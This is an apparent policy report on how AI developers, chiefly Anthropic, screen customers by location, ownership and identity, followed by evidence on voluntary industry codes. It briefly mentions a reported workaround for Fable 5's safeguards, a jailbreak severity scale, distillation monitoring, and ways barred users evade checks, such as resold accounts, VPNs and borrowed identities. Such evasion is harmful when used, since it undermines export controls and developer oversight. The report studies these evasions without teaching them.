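When a company applies, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number, plus an identity document from the person applying. The registration number shows that the company exists but doesn't identify its owners, who can be hard to find. Singapore, for instance, keeps its register of company controllers closed to the public, and in 2022 the EU's top court struck down a rule that gave the public access to ownership registers.

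Indirect ownership complicates this further. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the software firm, below a 50% threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, which controls the software firm, so a rule that follows control down the chain would exclude the firm. A developer has to decide which method to use and then find the shareholdings.

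After sign-up, the developer can monitor for accounts that share a payment card, sign in from several countries in one day, or send thousands of similar questions, as someone collecting answers for distillation might. Monitoring can catch a customer who passed every earlier check and then gave someone else the account. It doesn't identify the user, though, and innocent customers can look much the same, such as a company that tests chatbots and also sends thousands of similar questions.

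Developers can use monitoring to decide whom to ask for documents. Anthropic may ask for them after a connection from an unsupported area or signs of unauthorised resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). It hasn't published the exact triggers, as Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted. One theory from the forum NodeSeek, relayed in CNews' *Мы запрещаем вам все* (2026), is that Anthropic gives every account a hidden score that falls with suspicious behaviour, but nobody has confirmed this. Keeping the triggers secret makes the checks harder to dodge, but also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well they work.

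### Anthropic's rules from 2024 to November 2026

In its early terms for customers who bought Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) allowed use only in countries it supported and banned customers from using Claude to train competing models. A Chinese company could satisfy the location rule by using Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred organisations whose ownership puts them under control from an unsupported region, "regardless of where they operate". This includes any organisation in which companies based in such regions own more than 50%, directly or indirectly. Anthropic's main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever their staff are, and that the companies could use distillation to improve their own models.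 The rule could affect groups including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, according to a Financial Times report that The Decoder relayed.

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as CNA reported. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so a loss of $200 million would be about 4% of it. The estimate is hard to check, and the period it covers is unclear. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China, told AFP that this was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. But he thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because Chinese groups were already choosing Chinese models.

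Anthropic clearly didn't remove all its barred customers in 2025. Customers that broke its rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). The estimate covers more than Chinese-owned firms, but it suggests that a rule in the terms of service does little until the company starts checking that customers follow it.

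The identity checks began in April 2026. Anthropic applied them selectively, so a user could go for months without seeing one.

On 8 October Anthropic announced a new version of its regional policy, which took effect on 12 November. Anthropic called it a clarification of the 2025 rule, though some Russian media reported it as a new ban, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026). The policy excludes organisations registered or headquartered in an unsupported region, including their staff wherever they are, and foreign companies under majority ownership or control from such a region. It covers the Claude app, the coding tools, the programming interface (API), and Claude models sold through cloud platforms and resellers. Anthropic said it tightened the rules because of its stock market listing and because it wanted to remove customers who broke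 them, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*.

Under this policy, an engineer at a Moscow bank can't use Claude for the bank, even while working from Berlin. A Russian citizen who lives in Berlin and works for an independent German company can, because citizenship alone isn't a ground for exclusion, according to The Geek. Whether that person could use Claude in a company of their own is less clear. The 2025 announcement gave ownership by companies as its example, but 72news.ru reports that the new policy also covers firms that citizens of unsupported countries own or control. If that is correct, a Russian founder in Berlin couldn't use Claude in their own business.

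### OpenAI and the other American developers

OpenAI also keeps a list of supported countries, and China isn't on it. Until mid-2024, developers in China could often reach its API anyway. In June 2024 OpenAI warned them that it would block traffic from unsupported places starting 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use the models from data centres outside China. A Chinese company could therefore lose access through OpenAI and keep it through Microsoft without breaking either company's rules.

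In April 2025 OpenAI introduced organisation verification for API customers who wanted its more advanced models. Someone at the organisation had to show a government ID from a supported country, and one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The limit makes it slower to open verified accounts in bulk. But the check identifies a person at the organisation, and that person may not know who ultimately owns it.

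OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, is mainly meant to keep hacking tools from criminals. Security professionals who verify their identity can do defensive work that the models might otherwise refuse. The programme shows that a developer can ask for more proof as a model's abilities become more dangerous, instead of applying one check to everyone.

Google publishes a list of places where developers may use its Gemini models through the API. In 2025 the list left out mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia. These OpenAI and Google measures are not ownership rules. If Cook was right that Anthropic's ownership rule was the first from a major US developer, then OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had no public rule of this kind in September 2025. It is unclear whether any has adopted one since, or what xAI requires of Grok customers beyond an account and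 payment. Private contracts may be stricter than public terms.

The differences matter because customers can partly replace one model with another. If a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore loses access to Claude but can still buy Gemini or Grok, Anthropic gives up revenue and the subsidiary loses only what Claude does better than those models.

### How finely a developer can sort its users

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to sort its users by nationality, and Anthropic could not do it in time. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work.

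On 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered the workaround minor. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

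Anthropic had been checking some users' documents since April, but those checks would have been little help that evening. The company said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Checking 200 million people at a rate of a million a day would take 200 days. Many Americans would also have shown a driving licence, which Anthropic accepts as identification but which doesn't prove citizenship, since foreign residents can hold one too.

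Users are even harder to identify when they reach a model through a business. A software company with 50,000 users may connect its product to Claude through a single API key, and the developer usually can't tell which user caused each request. Some requests come from automated agents that no individual is directing at the time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) therefore advised customers to trace every internal tool that could call the two models and to find out whether foreign employees or contractors could reach them. Only the customer has that information, just as only the operator at the bottom of the chip supply chain knows who its tenants are.

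Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of vetted cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while the restrictions on Fable stayed in place. This short list was much easier to manage because Anthropic could restore Mythos to those organisations by name. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable to users globally the next day. Some earlier reports had described a restored Fable with compulsory identity checks and blocking by nationality, but Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) found no support for these claims and corrected its own account.

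Anthropic's explanation is believable, although it opposed the order and so had some reason to stress how impractical the order was. A company can face civil penalties for an export violation it didn't intend, which makes it much safer to block too many people than too few. With six months' notice, Anthropic could probably have sorted many of its business customers by contract and many individuals by passport. It may still need to sort them, because it has told investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

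### Customers the developer doesn't deal with

Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Amazon and Google collect the payment from customers who buy this way, so Anthropic can't rely on its own card and billing checks and depends on what the two companies know and are willing to share.

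Selling Claude through Amazon's and Google's platforms could make the checks on customers better or worse. Both companies have large compliance departments and may have billed the same customer for ten years, so they may know far more about it than Anthropic would learn from a registration number. But they also earn money on each sale, about 16 cents of every dollar by Reuters' calculation, which gives them some of the same reasons as a chip distributor to overlook a doubtful buyer. They also sell their own AI models, so a customer that loses access to Claude may switch to another model on the same platform.

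Anthropic tries to enforce its regional policy through contracts. Its commercial terms bind business customers and their users to the policy. Customers must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information, according to Anthropic. These terms give the company grounds to ask questions or end a contract. Under them, Anthropic learns that a customer in Malaysia has a Chinese parent company only if the customer or the cloud company discloses it.

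Agreeing to keep no data can also limit a developer's ability to monitor a customer. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want the developer to delete their questions and answers immediately. Under such a contract, the developer can still screen each exchange as it happens and count the requests, but it can't later compare what different accounts asked. This makes distillation, in particular, harder to detect, because a single algebra question looks innocent, and the evidence is 40 accounts working through the same list of questions over several weeks.

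Anthropic gave up some of this business flexibility with Fable 5 by requiring customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, mainly to investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that the change "carries real costs for us with customers". The newsletter thezvi, discussing Anthropic's share prospectus, listed data retention among the company's commercial difficulties in the third quarter of 2026. The retained data could also help investigators find distillation, but if someone spread their questions over six months, any 30-day window would contain only a small part of the pattern. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or the cloud company holds the data of customers who use the model through a cloud platform.

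### Sharing warnings between competitors

An organisation that Anthropic bans can open an account with OpenAI the same day. Developers could make this harder by warning each other about the payment cards, internet addresses and question patterns that banned organisations have used.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in AI models. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to share signs of distillation, but that doubts about competition law were limiting what they exchanged. The forum does not appear to have published a list of the signs that members must report or a deadline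 for reporting them.

US competition law leaves room for companies to warn each other about threats. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. A 2015 law exempted the exchange of "cyber threat indicators" from antitrust law. Congress let that law lapse in September 2025 and then revived it temporarily. Even when the law is in force, it may not cover warnings about distillation, because a paying customer who asks a very large number of questions isn't obviously a cyber threat.

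Agreeing to refuse the same customers is riskier for developers. Courts can treat such an agreement as a group boycott, and many of these customers are rival AI developers. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the US Supreme Court indicated that courts should automatically condemn a boycott mainly when powerful firms cut off a competitor from something it needs to compete. If three leading developers jointly refused a smaller one, their agreement might fit that description. They could answer that the smaller company used false identities or broke their terms, but they would be safer if they shared technical signs and each decided alone whether to close an account.

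Privacy promises also limit what developers can share with each other. Anthropic tells users that it will share their identity data only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. It can therefore warn OpenAI about a suspicious pattern of questions, but sending a copy of the user's passport would break that promise.

The June shutdown led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. It doesn't cover distillation or false identities. Anthropic also promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. If other developers do the same, officials could pass warnings between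 them, which would avoid some of the difficulty of competitors dealing with each other directly.

### What the checks cost users

Identity checks require people to trust several companies with sensitive documents. Persona Identities, an outside firm, collects and holds the ID images and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can view them, such as when a user appeals, but it doesn't copy them to its own systems and has promised not to train models on them. These limits are sensible, but the stored images are still attractive to thieves. In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor.

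The checks also exclude people whom the rules allow. In The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации*, a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa reported that Anthropic closed their account right after they submitted a Russian passport. New Zealand is a supported country, and The Insider could not establish why the account was closed. UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts* described similar failures, but also reported that some users passed with Russian driving licences. Holders of Chinese passports reported similarly mixed results to EconoTimes. One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept theirs.

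These reports come from users themselves, and some may have left out a VPN or a resold subscription. Anthropic had given no totals for checks or closures by 12 November, so nobody outside the company can calculate an error rate. But even an accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. If 2% of a million accounts belonged to barred users, and a check caught 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else, it would flag 18,000 barred accounts and 9,800 permitted ones. About 35% of the flags would be wrong.

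Other exclusions result from where a developer draws a boundary. Anthropic's list leaves out five regions of Ukraine, including all of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, although Ukraine still holds the cities of the same names. Residents of Zaporizhzhia lost access to Claude, and residents of Kherson reported that they couldn't buy subscriptions, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*. Companies registered there lose access even for staff who work in Kyiv. A developer could exclude only the occupied areas, but it would have to update the boundary as the front moves, and internet addresses often don't show which side a user is on.

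The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people lack official identification. Others have only a digital ID, a temporary paper document or an expired passport, none of which Anthropic accepts. Refugees probably lack an accepted document more often than most people.

MWS AI, a Russian AI company, estimated that fewer than 5% of the users in Russia whom Anthropic asked for identification had passed, according to CNews. The estimate is rough, since it rests on industry contacts, social media and a survey of paying users. If it is about right, the document check stops most people who face it in a barred country. But deliberate cheats may have less trouble than someone like the Russian in New Zealand, who had only their own passport, because a cheat can pay a stranger in a permitted country to take the selfie and supply a document that works.

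### Why downloadable weights fall outside these checks

All of these measures depend on the developer running the model. If it publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't close users' accounts or see what they ask. It can require a name and country before the first download, as Meta has done with its Llama models, but anyone who has the files can pass copies to others. The licence still applies, but it is hard to enforce against a user abroad whom the developer can't identify. Researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama by 2024, although Meta's licence forbids military use.

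Export controls don't fill this gap. Even the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule exempted published weights from its licence requirement.

Several American companies that sell access to hosted models also publish the weights of other models. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, Google publishes its Gemma models, Microsoft publishes Phi, and xAI has released older versions of Grok. A Chinese company that can't open an OpenAI account can therefore still download an OpenAI model. That model is weaker than OpenAI's best, but OpenAI can't take it back or monitor how the company uses it. Anthropic has not released the weights of any Claude model.

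Barred users can also turn to models from other countries. A company that runs DeepSeek or Qwen on its own servers does not have to pass an American developer's identity checks. According to CNews, MWS AI told the Russian news agency TASS that more than half of the companies it deals with planned to use open Chinese models more within three months, and that some had started preparing their own computers to run them. MWS AI sells AI services in Russia and may gain from the change, so its figure deserves some caution.

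## Theory and statistics on whether voluntary codes change what companies do

A company can lose sales by checking its customers carefully, and it can often claim to check them without doing so and not be caught. Economists can work out fairly simply when a seller has reason to be careful. Researchers have also tested whether voluntary codes work, mainly among American chemical manufacturers. There appears to be no comparable statistical study of AI chips or hosted models, so the best available figures come from other industries.

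### What a doubtful sale is worth to the seller

Suppose a server maker gets an order from a new trading company in Malaysia. The sale would earn a profit of $5 million. There is a 10% chance that the buyer will divert the servers and, if it does, a 10% chance that investigators will trace them to the server maker. A traced diversion would cost the server maker $50 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. With these invented numbers, the expected loss is:

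10% × 10% × $50 million = $0.5 million

This expected cost is a tenth of the profit, so a seller that cares only about money makes the sale. It would break even if the buyer were certain to divert the servers, because 100% × 10% × $50 million is $5 million. The harm to national security doesn't enter the calculation, since the seller doesn't bear it.

| Change to the example | Profit at stake | Expected loss | Does the seller go ahead? |
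|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Investigators trace 40% of diversions | $5 million | $2 million | Yes |
| A traced diversion costs $300 million, because other customers leave | $5 million | $3 million | Yes |
| Both of these changes | $5 million | $12 million | No |
| Another customer would take the servers at a profit of $4.8 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | No |

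The effect of penalties and lost reputation is multiplied by the chance of detection, so a large fine does little if investigators rarely find anything. The last row matters a good deal for AI chips. While chips are scarce, a seller that refuses one buyer can sell to the next and loses very little money. Nvidia's official cloud partners get preferred access to scarce chips, which suggests that Nvidia often has another buyer waiting. Nvidia's promises will become more expensive to keep if supply catches up with demand.

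Often the seller is deciding whether to investigate a buyer at all. Suppose a site visit costs $50,000 and exposes 80% of the buyers who plan to divert. In the original example, a seller that turns away an exposed buyer gives up $5 million in profit and avoids an expected loss of $5 million, so it gains nothing from the visit and loses the $50,000 it spent. If investigators traced 20% of diversions instead of 10%, the seller would avoid an expected loss of $10 million, for a net gain of $5 million per exposed buyer. A visit would expose such a buyer 8% of the time, so it would be worth $400,000 on average, or eight times its cost. It can therefore take much less enforcement to make a seller check its customers than to make it turn away every doubtful one.

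A seller may still prefer not to check, because the penalty is heavier for shipping after a visit that found something suspicious than for shipping without a visit. The legal definition of knowledge, which covers deliberate avoidance, reduces the advantage of not checking, as does the presumption added in November 2026. Incentives inside the company also matter, because the salesperson who earns the commission usually isn't the one who pays the fine years later.

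A scandal can also lead to new rules for the whole industry. Suppose a traced diversion raises the chance of a rule that would cost the industry $2 billion by 10 percentage points. A seller with 5% of the market would bear $100 million of that cost, so the threat adds $10 million to its loss from a traced diversion. Its expected loss on the doubtful order rises only from $0.5 million to $0.6 million. For a seller with 80% of the market, the expected loss rises to $2.1 million. The threat of regulation therefore gives a dominant company like Nvidia far more reason for caution than it gives a small distributor, which can leave the effort to others. In theory, a code can survive this free riding. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* describes a model by Dawson and Segerson in which a large enough group of firms may keep its promises while others do nothing,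 because those firms would pay the most if the code failed and regulation followed.

### Who joins a code, and where refused buyers go

Companies with something to hide may be especially keen to join a voluntary code. Customers and officials see membership as a sign that a company is responsible, which most helps companies that would otherwise look bad. Economists call this adverse selection. A related problem, moral hazard, arises after a company joins. If outsiders can't see what members do, a member can benefit from the code's reputation without following the code.

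A badge without monitoring tends to attract the wrong companies. A neocloud with doubtful tenants, for example, might value an official partner's badge more than a neocloud with well-known tenants would. If joining exposes members to monitoring, the selection can run the other way, because optional monitoring tends to attract companies that hardly need it. The established clouds that tested Fleet Intelligence, for instance, had little to fear from it.

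The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary codes as clubs. Only members get a club's benefits, so companies may accept costly rules to join and remain members. Suppose membership brings in $3 million of extra business a year and the required checks cost $1 million. A member that skips the checks saves $1 million but loses $3 million if the club catches and expels it. Cheating is profitable if the chance of expulsion is below one in three. Potoski and Prakash compare clubs by whether they have outside audits, publish the results and punish members that break the rules. Nvidia's partner programme offers the benefits of a club, but Nvidia has announced no penalties for breaking its monitoring requirement.

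Even a strict voluntary code can fail if refused buyers can try other sellers. Suppose ten distributors each catch 80% of barred buyers, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten refuse a given buyer is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so a barred buyer who tries all ten would get the chips about 89% of the time. If nine distributors caught every barred buyer but the tenth did not screen at all, any barred buyer who found the tenth could still get the chips.

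This movement from seller to seller, which economists call displacement, makes smuggling harder. Each attempt takes time and may prompt a report to the authorities, and the careless seller may have little stock or charge more. Investigators also have fewer places to watch if refused buyers gather at a few sellers. So it matters whether displacement cancels the benefit of a careful seller or only reduces it.

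### Responsible Care and the members' pollution

The best-studied voluntary code is Responsible Care. The main American association of chemical manufacturers, now called the American Chemistry Council, created it in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% by 1990.

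The code contained more than 100 management practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution, plant safety and how distributors handled products. It told members to work on reducing waste but not how much to cut. Members assessed themselves each year, and their chief executives signed the reports. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none when King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code worked.

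They used federal reports of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for more than a pound of alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally release for its size and branch of the industry, and scored it by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

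As adverse selection predicts, companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and so were companies in more polluting sectors. But large companies, well-known companies and those that mainly made chemicals also joined more often, and these had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Some companies may therefore have joined to disguise a poor record, and others to protect a valuable reputation.

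Members then improved more slowly than other companies. The gap was fairly small, at 0.045 a year on a pollution scale where a company's yearly change typically varied by about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The result is stronger evidence that the code didn't speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

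Toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half across the industry during this time. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. They also note that their finding could be skewed, because members would have looked dirtier than they were if they reported their releases more honestly in 1990.

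Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared the membership of four American trade codes, including Responsible Care. They concluded that such codes tend to attract companies that pollute more, unless the codes have an explicit penalty such as expulsion. This fits the club theory well, although four codes are a small sample and differ in more than their penalties.

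Companies chose whether to join the code, which weakens King and Lenox's main comparison. If those that joined would have found it harder to cut pollution anyway, the comparison makes the code look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that would push a company to join without directly changing pollution at the plant under study.

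Their earlier working paper gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has already agreed to some of the work. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, even though nothing has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar ones owned by non-members can isolate the effect of membership, provided Dow doesn't carry cleaner methods from New Jersey to Louisiana.

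With this approach, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with similar plants outside the code. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions. Their working paper, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no reduction on average, and several versions of the analysis showed an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size. The size of the harm therefore seems to depend on the sample and the method. The failure to find any benefit is more secure, because two research teams got that result with different methods.

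### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same economists got a very different result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a fall of 69.3%. When they matched members with non-members that had similar recorded characteristics, they estimated a much smaller fall of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants.

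There are reasons to doubt the larger estimate. The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members', at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated benefit depends on a statistical model, which puts the members' rate without the code at 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. Members may have run much more dangerous plants, but that is a large adjustment. The dataset contained only 304 accidents, each of which killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and there was no clear effect on fatal accidents. The smaller estimate is probably safer to rely on, though the matching it uses can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

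If the safety benefit is real, companies' incentives help to explain it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out that an accident damages the company's own property and raises its insurance and legal costs. Better safety often requires little more than managers' attention, and workers have an interest in it too. The code drew some of that attention by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and answer to other executives at regular meetings. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often required expensive new equipment, and some of the chemicals were unregulated, so companies earned nothing by releasing less of them.

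Preventing diversion looks more like preventing pollution than preventing accidents. A diverted server earns the seller a normal profit, and most of the damage falls on others. The seller faces losses comparable to those from an accident only if somebody traces the server. Some checks pay for themselves, such as those that catch stolen payment cards or buyers who won't pay. A code can probably spread these with little enforcement. It would be risky to expect the same of a check that mainly makes the seller refuse orders from customers with plenty of money.

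### What outside certification added

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify members' management systems. The requirement took effect in 2005, and all members had to complete an audit by the end of 2007. This gave Responsible Care one of the features that are important in club theory.

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared how pollution releases changed at members' and non-members' plants before and after the certification requirement. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of changes that hit the whole industry, such as a recession. They found no statistically significant effect across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation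 of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement.

The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), an earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, reports that a company had to show it had a system for setting and reviewing goals, but didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. A certificate's reliability also depends on the auditor, whom the audited company usually pays. The association had still never expelled a member for breaking the code, so a bad audit posed a limited threat.

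According to the same draft, government rules also grew to cover more of the code's activities, from 13% in 1988 to 75% by 2002. Outsiders lost interest in members' promises to do what the law already required. The same could happen to a voluntary code on AI chips if it covered only the questions that the November 2026 rule made compulsory.

Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside audits of a company's systems. Vidovic and colleagues consider the studies by Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) the most systematic. Both found that certified plants cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, though another study in the review found a weak effect in the opposite direction. Companies chose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, whereas Responsible Care required certification of every member,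 so some of the apparent success may be due to better companies volunteering. That can't be the whole explanation if the two favourable studies corrected for it well, but it is a reason to give the Responsible Care results more weight when predicting what a compulsory certificate would do.

Andrew King himself is more hopeful. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The association still requires outside audits. In 2024 its members began reporting more data on their air emissions, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Measuring Our Progress to Enhance Our Performance*. These data may be more useful than another certificate, because outsiders can compare emissions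 from year to year.

### When manufacturers check their distributors

Responsible Care seems to have changed how chemical manufacturers dealt with their distributors, a kind of behaviour that closely resembles the checks on chips. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash describes interviews at 16 mid-sized chemical companies. All 16 demanded much more of distributors than before the code and had begun to audit the safety of the carriers that moved their goods. A few had stopped using distributors that fell short.

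The distributors responded with a stricter code of their own. Many had signed contracts that let manufacturers audit them at will, and they wanted a single inspection instead of one from each supplier. From 1998 their association required members to accept visits from an outside auditor, and it removed nine companies that refused. It had removed three others in 1995 for refusing an earlier check of their written policies. By April 2000 the auditor had made more than 120 inspections and told three companies to correct their systems and be inspected again.

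Expulsion was easier here because a manufacturer can simply stop selling to a distributor, while a manufacturers' association depends on its members' fees and hesitates to punish them. Nash suggests that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on their trading partners. Nvidia's demands on neoclouds follow the same pattern, and Nvidia has more power over its buyers than any single chemical company had, because those buyers have few good alternatives.

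But the distributors' code has not been tested the way Responsible Care has. In Nash's account, nobody measured whether its members spilled fewer chemicals or sold less to unsuitable buyers. The association also kept the names of expelled companies secret, so another supplier might not have known to avoid them. The basic audit checked whether procedures existed. Eighteen manufacturers found this so inadequate that they paid for a second kind of inspection, which recorded how a distributor actually unloaded hazardous chemicals. A chip supplier could similarly check a sample of a neocloud's tenants itself, instead of reading the neocloud's written policy on them.

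### A gun dealer in Milwaukee

The closest statistical evidence on diversion comes from guns. American dealers cannot legally sell to people with serious criminal records, who often send somebody else to buy for them. When police recover a gun at a crime, they can use its serial number to find the dealer that first sold it. Researchers measure diversion by counting guns recovered within a year of sale, because these have often passed quickly to criminals.

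A gun shop near Milwaukee had sold more than half of the guns that the city's police recovered from criminals soon after sale. In May 1999, after bad publicity about its record, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, compared recoveries before and after the change. Recently sold crime guns from the shop fell by 73%, and recently sold crime guns in Milwaukee from all dealers fell by 44%. The number of small, cheap handguns among them fell by 96%.

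If the shop had supplied 55 of every 100 recently sold crime guns, a 73% fall in guns from the shop would remove 40 of them. The total fell by 44, so other dealers don't seem to have filled the gap.

Webster and colleagues (2012) found more displacement in the later study, *Temporal Association Between Federal Gun Laws and the Diversion of Guns to Criminals in Milwaukee*. They estimated that while the shop had stopped selling the cheap handguns, diversion from it fell by 68%, but diversion from other dealers rose by 43%. Assuming again that the shop had supplied 55 of every 100 guns, it would have supplied 37 fewer and the other dealers 19 more. Displacement would then have cancelled about half of the benefit, leaving a net fall of 18.

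The later study also covered a 2003 federal law that restricted the release of data linking crime guns to dealers and gave dealers other protections. After the law passed, the number of the shop's guns that reached criminals within a year of sale roughly tripled (a 203% increase). The incentive calculation predicts this rise, because the shop had changed its practices under public pressure and the new law made similar publicity less likely.

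Evidence from one shop supports only limited conclusions. Neither change was an experiment, and something else in Milwaukee may have shifted at about the same time. The shop also withdrew a product, which is a blunter measure than checking each buyer and resembles Nvidia's halt of server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries more than a know-your-customer check. Police recover thousands of guns, but investigators recover few smuggled chips, so a chip distributor's record is much less likely to become public.

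Other research bears on where barred buyers get guns by tracing crime guns to the dealers who sold them. A 1998 federal study found that 1.2% of dealers had sold more than 57% of the guns traced from crimes, according to *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*. Dealers who sell more guns will naturally have more of them turn up at crimes, so this figure doesn't prove that a few careless dealers cause most of the trouble. In the California data, 10% of dealers accounted for 95% of crime guns, but the concentration was much weaker once the researchers adjusted for each dealer's sales. Comparisons of chip distributors would need the same adjustment, since the largest distributor might have the most diverted chips even if it were the most careful.

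*Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery* followed guns sold in California from 1996 to 2021. Even with sales volume taken into account, a gun was more likely to turn up at a crime if the authorities had blocked a larger share of the dealer's earlier sales. Barred buyers seem to favour certain shops, and some manage to buy guns there even though others are blocked. A chip supplier could look for the same pattern by asking its distributors how many orders they refuse and why. A high number might mean that a distributor is careful, that smugglers often approach it, or both, so the supplier would need to look closer before drawing a conclusion.

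### The case for making checks compulsory

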